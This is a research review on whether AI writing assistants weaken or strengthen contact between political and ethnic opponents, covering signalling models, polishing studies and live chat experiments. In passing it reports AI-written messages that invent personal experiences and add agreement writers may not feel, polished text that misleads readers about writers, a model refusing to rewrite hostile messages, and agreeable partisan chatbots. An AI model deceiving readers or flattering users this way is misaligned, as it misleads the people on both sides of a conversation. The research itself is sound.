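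Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, apply the idea to mental effort. A detailed apology persuades because working out how one has hurt somebody takes thought, and a person who didn't care would not bother. If a language model can produce the same apology from a one-line prompt, the victim learns much less from it. They also describe proof of knowledge, in which people show that they understand something by doing what would be very hard otherwise. The assistant's version of Dana's message restates Cole's worry about burdening people who follow the law. If she had written it herself, Cole could conclude that she understood his point. Because the assistant wrote it, he could conclude only that she was willing to send it.

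Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the damage to be worst where people have no other grounds for trust, such as a shared history or a reputation to protect. Two strangers arguing in a chat window have neither.

AI assistance could make civility much weaker evidence of goodwill. Suppose that 200 writers each send one message, and that 100 of them feel goodwill towards their opponents. Writers with goodwill send a civil message 80 per cent of the time, and the others, who may be polite out of habit, do so 30 per cent of the time. Of the 110 civil messages, 80 come from writers with goodwill, so a civil message should raise a reader's belief in the writer's goodwill from 50 to 73 per cent. If an assistant lifts the two rates to 95 and 85 per cent, a civil message should raise that belief only to 53 per cent.

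| | Writers unaided | Writers with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil messages from 100 writers with goodwill | 80 | 95 |
| Civil messages from 100 writers without it | 30 | 85 |
| Belief in goodwill that a civil message supports | 80 ÷ 110 = 73% | 95 ÷ 180 = 53% |
| Belief in goodwill that an uncivil message supports | 20 ÷ 90 = 22% | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| Average belief of a reader who knows the true rates | 50% | 50% |
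| Average belief of a reader who does not know of the assistant | | 68% |

A reader who knows the new rates judges writers correctly on average but learns almost nothing from a civil message. A reader who doesn't know about the assistant is still 73 per cent confident that the writer of each civil message is well disposed towards him. Because 180 of the 200 messages are now civil, his average trust rises to about 68 per cent, although no writer has become better disposed towards him. This reader may be the common case, since Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that people judge a sender as if she had written unaided unless something prompts them to think of AI.

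Writers who refuse the assistant also get less credit for patient words than they used to. If half of all writers use it and readers know this but can't tell which half, a civil message supports a belief of 60 per cent. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) warns of a race in which everyone has to express more warmth to achieve the same effect.

Real AI assistants can remove the signs of a writer's hostility. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had language models polish messages that people had already rated for hostility, politeness and other qualities. One model turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a remark that another incident was only a matter of time. Other programs then estimated each writer's hostility from the polished text. After the heaviest editor, Llama-3.1-8B, changed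 36 per cent of the text, their ability to rank writers by hostility fell to 42 per cent of its original level. Retraining a program on polished text recovered only 39 per cent of the loss, because messages of very different hostility had become nearly identical. Readers may therefore not learn to detect hostility in polished messages even with experience, though they might notice things that these programs missed.

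The lightest editor, Qwen3-14B, changed only 10 per cent of the text and preserved 94 per cent of the programs' ability to rank hostility. This fits Wojtowicz and DeDeo's caveat that a signal becomes uninformative only when AI makes it equally easy for everyone to send. If AI halves the effort for both sincere and insincere people, some difference in effort remains.

The effect also depends on who accepts the help. Dana could have kept her original message, and an opponent with no goodwill might well do so. If the assistant raised civility among people with goodwill to 95 per cent and left the others at 30 per cent, a reader could be 95 ÷ 125 = 76 per cent confident that the sender of a civil message had goodwill, slightly more than before. The signal argument holds only if the assistant helps hostile people more than friendly ones. Hostile people have more room to improve, but they may also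 be less willing to accept a suggestion.

Unaided wording may be poor evidence of kindness. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort a language model that played a person in trouble. How empathetic people considered themselves was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy. If kind people often write clumsily, the true rates without AI may be closer together than 80 and 30, and readers have less to lose from AI mediation.

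### When the assistant changes how the conversation goes

The calculation assumes that the assistant changes how the messages look but not how people feel. But Dana's "lazy excuse" could provoke Cole into saying something worse, and after a few more messages they might dislike each other far more than when they started. An assistant can intervene before the insult arrives, whereas a moderator usually deletes it after someone has read it. Preventing such exchanges could help a lot, because bad encounters seem to affect prejudice more strongly than good ones.

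Suppose that an ordinary argument wins over as many people as it alienates, so that half still bear goodwill at the end. With the assistant, arguments stay calm and 65 per cent bear goodwill. If people with goodwill still write civilly 95 per cent of the time and people without it 85 per cent, a reader who knows about the assistant should now be 67 per cent confident that the writer of a civil message bears goodwill, up from 53 per cent. A reader who does not know about the assistant puts the chance of goodwill at 68 per cent on average, almost the same as before, but this is now only 3 points too high instead of 18.

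A survey that asks only readers how much they trust their partners would give the same result in both cases, so researchers also have to ask the writers how they feel. Even then, they would struggle to identify what caused any change. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) notes that the two participants produce a conversation jointly, so an experimenter can assign people to a chatbot or an assistant but not to a civil conversation. Comparing the chats that stayed civil with those that didn't would be misleading, because people who were already friendly are more likely to have civil chats. The safe comparison is between everyone who received the assistant and everyone who didn't, however their chats turned out.

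There is some reason to expect AI mediation to change how these conversations go. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that people often know they should acknowledge an opponent's view but fail to do so during a disagreement, when an assistant can suggest wording. It also notes that users may decline the suggestion, and that readers may think less of a message if they suspect AI wrote it.

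In places with recent violence, the alternative to AI mediation may be unsupervised contact. *Unveiling the Power of AI*, an account of a trial with 128 people from three ethnic groups in Afghanistan, explains that such contact can increase anxiety and stereotyping, and that the organisers struggled to find human intermediaries whom both sides would trust. Groups with an AI facilitator ended with less prejudice and anxiety than groups without one. The facilitator joined the discussion and did not rewrite anyone's messages, so the result supports using AI to prevent bad encounters more than using it to reword messages.

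### Practice at disagreeing

Direct contact may work partly because it is uncomfortable. *Inclusive social norms and nationals' positive intergroup orientations toward refugees* describes a contact threshold. Occasional meetings with strangers from another group can make people anxious, and they may then avoid further meetings. If the meetings continue, the anxiety falls, and at some point contact starts to reduce prejudice. On this view, Dana needs to write a few replies that go badly, notice that nothing terrible follows and learn what works. Cole needs practice too, because if he only reads messages that an assistant has softened, he may be less able to cope with an opponent who writes without one.

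Studies of quite different skills suggest that help can interfere with learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants who asked an AI for help did worse than others once the AI was no longer available. People who struggle with puzzles may also ask for more help, which would explain part of the difference. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI advice improved people's results in a game but gave them no reliable advantage when they later played alone. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31).

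Arguing with an opponent is not much like either task. An AI can supply the right answer to a puzzle, but a person in an argument also has to manage her temper. That could make practice more important for arguments, or it could mean that results from puzzles have little bearing on them. However, Hata and colleagues found something similar in contact itself. Some of their Japanese participants relied on a chatbot that spoke for Chinese students to imagine those students' point of view for them.

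The best reply is that an assistant can teach people as well as do the work for them. In the puzzle study, later skill depended less on how often people asked for help than on how much of the reasoning they still did themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also distinguishes uses that replace a person's own mental work from uses that support it. Its remedy was to tell people how their recent use of AI affected their own practice.

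Kumar and colleagues tested a coach of this kind. Each participant had three four-minute conversations with a model that played, for example, someone who had just lost a job. Some received comments from an AI coach after each conversation, but all wrote their own replies. In the coached group, 21.6 per cent improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9 per cent of those without feedback. Coached participants scored 0.46 to 0.59 standard deviations higher on drawing out, acknowledging and understanding the other's feelings. Another language model did the scoring, but human judges also tended to prefer the conversations that scored higher. Participants practised comforting a model, with no disagreement to handle, and the last test came minutes after the coaching.

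Dana's assistant is a ghostwriter by this standard because it writes the sentence for her. She might still learn from it, because she sees her message beside a better one and has to choose between them. If it instead flags "you people" as a phrase Cole will probably take as an insult and leaves her to rewrite the line, it is closer to a coach.

An assistant might also help people reach the contact threshold. Anxiety is highest in the earliest encounters, and Hata and colleagues review evidence that text chat lowers it by giving people time to revise what they say, which makes them more confident of leaving a good impression. An assistant gives them more of this control. But if people credit the program rather than themselves for the good impression, they may be just as anxious without it.

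### Anger that the other side may need to hear

The assistant removed an insult from Dana's message, but it also replaced "Kids are dying" with a far milder line about keeping a gun out of one school. Cole learns her position and her reason for it but not how strongly she feels, which may be the most important thing for him to know. People on opposite sides have to decide which disputes are worth a concession, and they can't do that if every complaint has the same even tone.

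Chen and Chen suggest that an assistant would have trouble removing abuse while keeping anger because people show fury through profanity, exclamation marks and words like "absolutely", which style guides call excessive. Llama-3.1-8B removed profanity from 82 per cent of the messages that contained it. It also refused to rewrite 7.5 per cent of the messages in the hostility test, nearly all of them among the most hostile, so a writer who depended on it would have had nothing to send. When the researchers asked two models to polish messages while keeping the writer's exact tone, one did not follow the instruction and the other followed it by changing almost nothing.

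The same measurements also contain evidence against this concern. After Llama edited the messages, the programs kept only 42 per cent of their original ability to rank them by hostility, but 86 per cent for distress and 93 per cent for strength of emotion. On this evidence, polishing removes contempt much more thoroughly than feeling, which is roughly what one would want. An insult can also distract from a grievance. If Cole had received the original message, he might have spent his reply defending himself against the word "lazy" and ignored the point about the children.

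The case that AI mediation weakens contact is stronger where one group has power over the other. *The Irony of Harmony* describes an experiment in which researchers gave one group more power than another, then had the two discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker group who discussed common ground expected fairer treatment than those who discussed differences, but the stronger group then treated them less fairly than they had expected. An AI assistant that steers every exchange towards common ground could encourage the same unrealistic expectations.

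Another possible explanation for the slight link outside the laboratory between contact and weaker support for change is that people with many friendly encounters have fewer hostile ones to protest about. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, found that the link disappeared once the analysis took account of unpleasant contact, which is associated with more support for change.

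That finding is reassuring about ordinary friendly contact, but less so about AI rewording. If hostile treatment leads a minority to demand change, a program that rewords the majority's contempt as courtesy hides that treatment without ending it. Hata and colleagues cite evidence that members of less powerful groups improve their view of the other side more consistently when their own perspective is heard than when they take the other side's. A softened complaint may still give them this benefit if someone reads it and responds. A chatbot can't provide that benefit unless it passes the complaint on.

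### Conversations that AI replaces

The remaining argument concerns meetings that never take place. Let *n* be the number of people who use the AI, *a* the lasting benefit to each of them compared with no contact, *m* the number whom it diverts from direct contact, and *d* the lasting benefit that direct contact would have given each of those people. The net gain is then

*n* × *a* − *m* × *d*.

The invented figures in the first section follow this formula, which implies that the AI does net harm when the share of its users whom it diverts from direct contact, *m* ÷ *n*, exceeds the value of an AI conversation relative to a direct one, *a* ÷ *d*. If an AI conversation is worth half as much as a direct one, the AI does net harm once it diverts more than half its users. The count *m* should also include people who lose a conversation partner, as Dana does if Cole talks to a chatbot instead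 of her.

Plausible values for *a* are small. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that people who had talked to a stand-in for the other party were 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards that party straight afterwards. A week later, the estimated effect ranged from 0.05 in that study to 0.12 when they pooled it with another. For *d*, estimates from meta-analyses of direct contact range from 0.08 to 0.29. If *a* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.29, the AI does harm if it diverts more than 17 per cent of its users. If *a* is 0.12 and *d* is 0.08, it does good even if it diverts all of them. These effects come from different people, comparisons and delays, so neither result is a forecast, but on current estimates the AI could do either good or harm. For a short call with a stranger, *d* may be close to zero, and for a friendship it is much larger.

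There is good evidence that AI displaces some human contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either two weeks or one day. The two-week group interacted in person more often than the one-day group (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt less lonely (by 0.10), but did not work noticeably longer or shorter hours. Some said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

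The study did not record who participants met. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about a tax form probably asks a person much like themselves instead, so the extra contact may rarely cross a political or ethnic line. Colleagues are the most likely exception, since people don't usually choose colleagues for their politics.

The evidence on companion chatbots points in the same direction but is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Of 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used the chatbots more heavily spent less time with other people in person. Both measurements came from that survey, so lonely people may have turned to the chatbots instead of the chatbots making them lonely.

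AI mediation might not weaken contact for many users because they have no direct contact to lose. Boland and Davidai (2024), in *Zero-sum beliefs and the avoidance of political conversations*, found that Israeli and American voters who thought that one side's gain in politics must be the other's loss tended to avoid discussing politics with opponents. *The Zoom solution* reports that other people avoid these conversations because they expect them to go worse than they would. When such people talk to an AI, they add AI-mediated contact without reducing their direct contact.

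Lira Luttges and colleagues measured the reluctance directly. Their participants chose repeatedly between talking about immigration with a supporter of the other party for three minutes and contemplating their own death for varying amounts of time. On average, they treated the conversation as equivalent to 9.65 minutes of contemplation when the opponent was a person and 5.06 minutes when it was an AI. In a later study, 67 per cent of people who had just talked to an AI opponent chose a real conversation with a member of the other party, compared with 61 per cent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. If that difference carried over into ordinary life, *m* would be negative and the AI would be adding direct contact. But in ordinary life, the alternative to talking to an opponent is rarely contemplating death, and people can talk to a friend instead.

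People can also talk to an AI that agrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots that defied people's expectations about the two parties reduced polarization. But users liked every version less than a chatbot that took their own party's side and agreed with them, and were less willing to have another such conversation. A chatbot that is a useful stand-in for an opponent may therefore struggle to attract users, while a flattering one could draw people away from contact with opponents without replacing that contact.

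### Which measurements would test each argument

A rating of warmth a few minutes after one conversation cannot settle any of these disputes. Each argument predicts a difference somewhere else.

| Argument | What to measure | Result that would support the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Civility loses its value as a signal | Writers' private feelings about their partners, and the partners' guesses about those feelings | Guesses are less accurate when writers have an assistant |
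| The assistant improves the conversation itself | Writers' private feelings before and after, in all chats with the assistant and all chats without it | Writers with the assistant end with more goodwill |
| People lose practice | A later conversation with a new opponent and no assistant, including people's anxiety beforehand | People who had earlier help are more anxious or handle the disagreement worse than people who never had it |
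| Softening hides grievances | Readers' estimates of what angers the writer and how much, against the writer's own account, and support for change in the weaker group | Readers of reworded messages underestimate the anger, or support for change falls while treatment stays the same |
| AI replaces direct contact | The number of conversations with outgroup members over several months, among people with and without access to the AI | People with access have fewer, and the loss outweighs what the AI conversations add |

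## Live experiments in which AI suggests the wording

The simplest way to find out whether an assistant like Dana's weakens contact is to have many pairs of opponents talk, give some of them the assistant and compare the results. Few researchers have done so. Argyle and colleagues ran the early landmark experiment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun policy. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have since run two more, one with pairs of strangers and one with small groups whose members could leave. All three used text chat and included people who talked without AI, so they can show how an assistant changes a conversation.

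Assistants that helped people acknowledge the other side generally did better than no assistant, while those that helped people argue their own case did no better and, by some measures, worse.

### What the assistant does to a message

Argyle and colleagues first asked people whether American gun laws should be stricter, were about right or should be less strict. They paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who gave either of the other answers, so some of the "opponents" were content with existing law. In randomly chosen conversations, one of the two people had an AI assistant.

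GPT-3 offers three alternatives to an intercepted message, each using a different technique. One restates the partner's point to show that the writer has heard it. Another validates the partner by acknowledging, without agreeing, that someone can legitimately hold the other view. The third makes the writer's message more polite.

Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the sociologist and study co-author Christopher Bail, gives an example in which a supporter of gun control types "You are incredibly naive". The restatement begins "I understand that you value guns", and the validating version expresses appreciation for the opponent's wish to protect democracy.

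The program intervened on a fixed schedule, whatever the tone of the message, because the team wanted to shape the whole conversation. Bail says the team did not design it to pull people back once they were already arguing. He presents it as a way to spread the techniques of skilled human mediators, who can reach only a tiny share of the people who quarrel online.

Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions (1,798 of 2,742). Politeness accounted for 40 per cent of the accepted versions, and restatement and validation for about 30 per cent each. The acceptance rate may be right, but the totals look too high and may count every suggestion twice. If half of the 787 conversations had an assistant, the planned four interventions in each would come to about 1,570. The analysis of tone also covers 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798.

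Compared with the originals, the accepted versions contained more positive emotion, hedging, agreement and acknowledgement of the other person. When the researchers used software to sort the messages by topic, the mix of topics was the same, so the assistant did not change the subject. But this is weak evidence that the messages kept their force, because "Kids are dying" and a mild remark about keeping guns out of schools could both count as messages about school safety.

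### Who gained from the suggestions

The writers' conversation partners gained most. Partners of writers who got at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in control chats of similar length, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood, and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. In chats long enough for all four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. Argyle and colleagues judge these effects comparable to those of programmes run by people.

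The assisted writers did not rate their conversations any better, unsurprisingly, since nobody was restating their views back to them. But their reciprocity rose nearly as much as their partners'. This bears on the worry that an assistant only makes hostile people look friendly, because in that case the writers' attitudes would not have changed. Writers who had just sent "I understand that you value guns" may have adjusted their attitudes to match, as Pettigrew's account of contact would predict, or they may have wanted their survey answers to be consistent with the message. Reciprocity also concerns opponents in general, so the result doesn't show what writers privately thought of their partners.

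Only 698 participants, or 44 per cent, were in chats that ran to the planned length. Most of the others still answered the final survey. To estimate the effect of longer exposure, the researchers compared assisted chats with control chats that lasted equally long. The comparison is fair only if the assistant did not influence who kept talking. If it made irritable people more likely to stay, for instance, the long assisted chats would contain more of them than the long control chats. The researchers ran several tests that support this assumption, but the 6-point figure still depends on it, whereas a comparison of everyone assigned to each condition would not.

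People's views on gun policy shifted slightly during the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring, because a tool that made opponents more agreeable by changing their minds would be persuading them. The result also suggests that the gains in respect did not depend on agreement.

Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that any of the effects had lasted when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Santoro and Broockman found that warmth from unassisted video calls also disappeared over that interval, so the fading isn't specific to AI assistance. The Argyle experiment therefore shows only a small, short-term difference between assisted and unassisted chats. It had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show how much the unassisted chats achieved, only that the assistant did not reduce it.

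### Which wording readers find open

Because writers chose among the three versions themselves, the gun-policy experiment cannot show which technique helped. Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024), in *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, separated the techniques by working with old messages instead of live talk. They collected about 2,000 comments and hostile or dissenting replies from four forums on the website Reddit, devoted to Democrats, Republicans, climate change and Black Lives Matter. GPT-4 then rewrote each reply in six ways:

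- hedging, with words such as "perhaps"
- elaboration, which asks for detail or repeats what the writer heard
- grounding, which names a belief that both people share
- acknowledgement, as in "I see where you're coming from"
- agreement on one point before the disagreement
- gratitude for the comment

Readers judged the rewritten replies significantly more receptive, meaning more open to the other view, than the originals. The rewrites also scored higher than versions GPT-4 produced from a prompt that asked for receptiveness but named no technique. They provoked relatively little negative emotion and more curiosity, and fewer readers thought the writer wanted to shut the discussion down.

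More toxic replies gained more from rewriting, though Kambhatla and colleagues had already excluded the most toxic ones because GPT-4 could rarely soften them without changing their meaning. An assistant therefore improves a reader's impression most when the writer's own words would have made the worst one. This is useful for preventing quarrels but a problem when the reader needs to know what the writer is like.

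Some of the techniques also add agreement or gratitude that the writer may not feel. The agreement technique most often added the phrase "I agree that", and the gratitude technique most often added "thank you for". Argyle and colleagues designed validation to avoid explicit agreement, yet even the validating versions that writers accepted contained more of it than the originals. A writer who accepts such a sentence makes a small concession that she might not have made herself, and her partner may hold her to it.

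These readers were outsiders who judged single replies to other people. They had no quarrel of their own, and nobody answered them back.

### Helping the writer or helping the pair

Commercial writing assistants usually adapt to the person using them. In *Relational AI* (2025), Claggett, Kraut and Shirado tested how this affects cooperation between opponents. They surveyed 482 people about their opinions and paired each with someone who either shared their views or didn't. Shirado (2025) describes the rest of the design in *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*. Some pairs chatted without AI, while others received suggestions from GPT-4. In the "personalised" version, GPT-4 had only the user's own survey answers. In the "relational" version, it had both partners' answers, so it adapted its style to whether they were allies or opponents.

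After the chat, the partners played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by betraying the other. People usually cooperate more with their own side. Personalised suggestions widened that gap, but with relational suggestions, cooperation between opponents rose to the level found between allies.

The game is a more demanding test than a question about feeling understood, because the researchers counted only pairs in which both people cooperated. If the assistant had only made hostile players sound friendly, some of them would have betrayed partners who trusted their messages, and those pairs would not have counted. The friendly messages seem to have reflected some goodwill, at least for the next few minutes. A wider gap between allies and opponents under personalised suggestions is harder to interpret, since it can come from allies cooperating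 more as well as opponents cooperating less.

The opponents here were people who had answered a survey differently. They did not have to belong to rival parties or see each other as members of a hostile group, so there may have been less prejudice for contact to reduce than between committed Democrats and Republicans.

### When people can leave the conversation

Because people outside the laboratory can leave a conversation they dislike, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) let participants change groups in *From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 557 Americans for sessions of about nine people each and divided every session into chat groups of two to four. Participants in each session discussed the issue on which they disagreed most, such as immigration or pandemic restrictions. After each of four three-minute rounds, they had a minute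 to read the other groups' conversations and then stay, move or start a new group.

In a third of the sessions, nobody had AI. In another third, an individual assistant using GPT-4o suggested wording based on each person's own opinion, with instructions to keep "reinforcing their stance (even if it is divisive)". In the rest, a relational assistant using the same model had the opinions of everyone in the group and tried to acknowledge other people's points and find common ground. For someone opposed to stricter immigration rules, the individual assistant suggested a remark about "fear-driven narratives". When the rest of the group disagreed with that person, the relational assistant mentioned children's safety first, then added that "supporting migrants can enrich our community in meaningful ways too".

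The main outcome was stance assortativity, a measure of segregation by opinion. It is 1 if people share groups only with those who agree with them, 0 if opinions mix at random and −1 if people share groups only with those who disagree. The researchers also tracked how far opinions differed within groups and between group averages, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | No AI | Individual assistant | Relational assistant |
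|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that came from the AI | none | 45.1% | 37.0% |
| Self-written messages, compared with no AI | | 24.2% fewer | 24.5% fewer |
| Change in segregation per round | +0.017 | +0.007 | −0.039 |
| Change per round in differences within groups | −0.029 | −0.076 | +0.039 |
| Change per round in the gap between groups | +0.108 | +0.292 | +0.048 |

Segregation fell with the relational assistant, a clear difference from the trend without AI (p = 0.004). The difference adds up to about 0.22 over four rounds. The individual assistant had no detectable effect on segregation (p = 0.608), but it widened the gap between groups' average opinions (p = 0.004). The gap could widen without a detectable change in segregation because people tended to gather in one large group while a few drifted off, and this drift was strongest with the individual assistant. Differences within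 groups rose with the relational assistant, but the rise was only marginally significant (p = 0.070).

The relational assistant changed which groups people left and joined. It did not make them more loyal to their groups, since about a third of participants switched groups after each round in every condition.

Huq and colleagues think that warmer exchanges keep people with different opinions together, and some of their evidence supports this. Without AI, messages became less positive as the opinions in a group grew further apart, and the relational assistant almost eliminated this effect. But on their estimates, a warmer conversation predicted a more varied group in the next round only if the group had sent more than about 30 messages, and groups without AI typically sent about 17. Groups were also not randomly assigned to be warm or talkative, so friendlier people may have attracted a wider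 mix for other reasons. The comparison between the three conditions is randomized, so its results hold even if warmth doesn't explain them.

People may have mixed more because the assistant hid disagreement rather than making it easier to tolerate. Participants could not see one another's survey answers and had to infer opinions from the chat, and when a message opens with the other side's concern, it is harder to tell which side the sender is on. The researchers could check this by asking participants to guess each other's opinions. If guesses were as accurate with the relational assistant as without it, tolerance would be the better explanation.

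The relational assistant also had an advantage over ordinary participants because its instructions listed every member's survey answers. Some of what looked like attentive listening drew on information that the others had given the researchers but never mentioned in the chat.

Both sets of instructions also told the model to imitate the user's vocabulary and to add something new, such as a story, every few turns. One sample was "I remember learning evolution in school and feeling conflicted". The model had no access to users' memories, and people left 96.3 per cent of the suggestions they used unedited, so a partner could easily have read about something in an opponent's life that never happened. This was probably uncommon, because software that scores messages for personal stories gave lower scores to conversations with either assistant than to those without one. But if contact works partly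 by teaching people what their opponents are like, inventing experiences does more harm than softening anger.

### Advice without an assistant

If an assistant helps by reminding people to acknowledge each other, a reminder alone might be enough. Huq and colleagues tested this in the latest version of their paper, now titled *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*. They added 20 sessions, for a total of 711 people in 80 sessions. The new participants learned the relational approach in a tutorial and kept the advice on their screens throughout, but wrote every message themselves. The advice had no detectable effect on segregation.

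The results for the original 60 sessions did not change between versions, but the interpretation did. The earlier abstract said that individual assistance leads people to "segregate into like-minded groups". This overstated the evidence, because segregation under that assistant was statistically indistinguishable from segregation without AI. The newer version concludes that only the relational assistant affected segregation, and that people seem to need continuing help to turn good intentions into changes in group membership.

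That may be right, but the extra sessions are weak support for it. The researchers registered them separately, in 2026, and did not randomly assign people from one pool to the advice or the assistant. With 20 sessions, they could also have missed a modest benefit. Even when one effect is statistically significant and another isn't, the two may be similar in size. The treatments also differed in more than the wording, because the assistant knew everyone's opinions and saved people the effort of typing.

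The result leaves open whether people can learn to disagree better. Advice on a screen is the same for everybody and never responds to what they write. Kumar and colleagues tested coaching that gave feedback on each person's own conversations, and it clearly improved how people expressed empathy. Kambhatla and colleagues hope that suggested rewordings could teach in a similar way, even when users reject them. Nobody has yet compared coaching, ghostwriting and no help in live conversations between opponents.

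### What partners knew, and what remained afterwards

It is hard to tell from these experiments how much of the benefit depends on partners not knowing that AI was involved. Argyle and colleagues gave the tutorial on the assistant only to the person who used it, and they don't mention telling the partner about it. Partners probably took the restatements as the writer's own work, so the extra 4 points for the conversation may partly reflect credit they gave the writer for GPT-3's wording. Other experiments test how people judge a writer they suspect of using AI.

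Huq and colleagues gave everyone in a session the same kind of assistant. Participants could see suggestions arriving and had good reason to think that others were sending them too, though they couldn't tell which messages were suggestions. Segregation still fell with the relational assistant. This is modest evidence that contact can help even when people suspect that AI suggested some of the messages, at least when everyone has the same help and no one can accuse an opponent of cheating.

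The experiments also differ in how far their outcomes reflect attitudes toward the other side as a whole. The gun-policy experiment found some generalization beyond the conversation partner, because democratic reciprocity covers everyone who disagrees about gun laws. The prisoner's dilemma measures trust in one person, and moving between groups measures whose company people choose. None of the main outcomes is a feeling thermometer for the opposing party's voters, so these results are hard to compare with the effects of 0.08 to 0.29 that meta-analyses find for direct contact.

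None of the three experiments gave people a new opponent and no assistant to test whether AI help had left them less practiced. The three-month survey of the gun-policy participants asked about attitudes, not about how they handled another argument.

The closest evidence comes from messages that people wrote themselves while the relational assistant was available. These were more positive (p = 0.006) and slightly more respectful than messages from people without AI, but no less toxic. People may have picked up the style of the suggestions. They may also have been answering friendlier partners, or have used the AI for awkward replies and typed only the pleasant ones themselves. They also wrote about a quarter fewer messages of their own, so they got less practice in the same time.

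Shirado reports one experiment in which researchers did take the help away, though it involved driving rather than conversation. Pairs of people remotely steered small robot cars along a narrow road. Each driver earned more by reaching the far end sooner, but pulling off the road slowed them down. Drivers without assistance learned to take turns giving way. The turn-taking broke down when automatic steering swerved for drivers to avoid a crash, and the selfish driving persisted after the researchers switched the automatic steering off halfway through.

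Automatic steering served each driver separately, as the individual and personalised assistants served each writer, and it removed the danger that had made drivers consider one another. An assistant that prevents every insult could similarly keep people who argue from learning the consequences of their own words. An assistant that keeps the other person's view in front of the writer might leave a better habit. The driving experiment can't show which would happen in conversation, but it shows that habits formed with help can continue after the help ends, and that researchers can test for this in a single session.

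## What readers infer from messages written with AI

The live experiments measured whether people felt understood, cooperated or stayed in mixed groups, but not whether they ended up with an accurate idea of their opponents. Cole could enjoy his chat with Dana and still be wrong about how strict she wants the law to be, how sure she is and how angry she feels.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, ran the largest test of this problem. They define a distortion as a systematic difference in how readers see a writer, caused by the writer's use of AI. An AI can change many words without causing a distortion if readers draw the same conclusions about the writer with and without the changes.

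### Comparing writers with themselves

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions from a pool of 100 on issues such as immigration, climate policy and compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote a paragraph for them, based on their rating, their list or their own paragraph. The writers edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion, and then chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

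Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases, even though they had already written their own and choosing the AI's saved them no effort. In about half of those cases, they said the AI's version expressed their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 people then each rated ten of the paragraphs on 29 questions about the writer's opinions, personality, emotions and background, and about the quality of the writing. The researchers did not mention AI. In the main comparison, they left out the 16 per cent of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not have sent the AI's in real life. Including two follow-up studies, the project had 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers.

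Every writer produced one paragraph alone and approved another written with AI, so the differences can't come from the kind of person who uses AI, as they could in a comparison of AI users with other people.

### The writer whom readers imagine

With AI, readers' impressions changed on all 29 questions. The table gives the changes most relevant to contact, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Readers' impression of the writer or the text | Change with AI (points) |
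|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |

Some of these changes are too small to matter. With 2.9 million ratings, even a shift of 0.8 points is statistically significant. But the rise in confidence is about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings for unassisted writers, as large as the increase in warmth that some cross-party conversations produce.

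AI also changed readers' guesses about who the writers were. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as great when the writer used AI. For example, if readers placed half of unassisted writers above a certain level, they would place about 84 per cent of assisted writers above it. Assisted writers seemed richer and much more likely to be native English speakers. This could protect some of them from prejudice, since readers may dismiss an argument in clumsy English. But if contact improves attitudes to a group only when the group member seems typical of it, a writer who appears unusually educated and prosperous may do less to improve attitudes to her side.

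AI help may change readers' impressions of a writer without making them less accurate, because unassisted writing can mislead too. Röttger and colleagues therefore compared readers' impressions with what the writers said about themselves. Readers were less accurate when AI had helped, even though many writers thought the AI had expressed their opinion better than they had.

### Friendlier in tone, further away in opinion

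Political scientists have found that Americans overestimate how far apart the two parties' supporters are. Direct contact can correct this if people discover that an opponent is more moderate than they assumed. AI assistance that makes opponents look more extreme works against that correction, even if it also makes their messages more pleasant to read.

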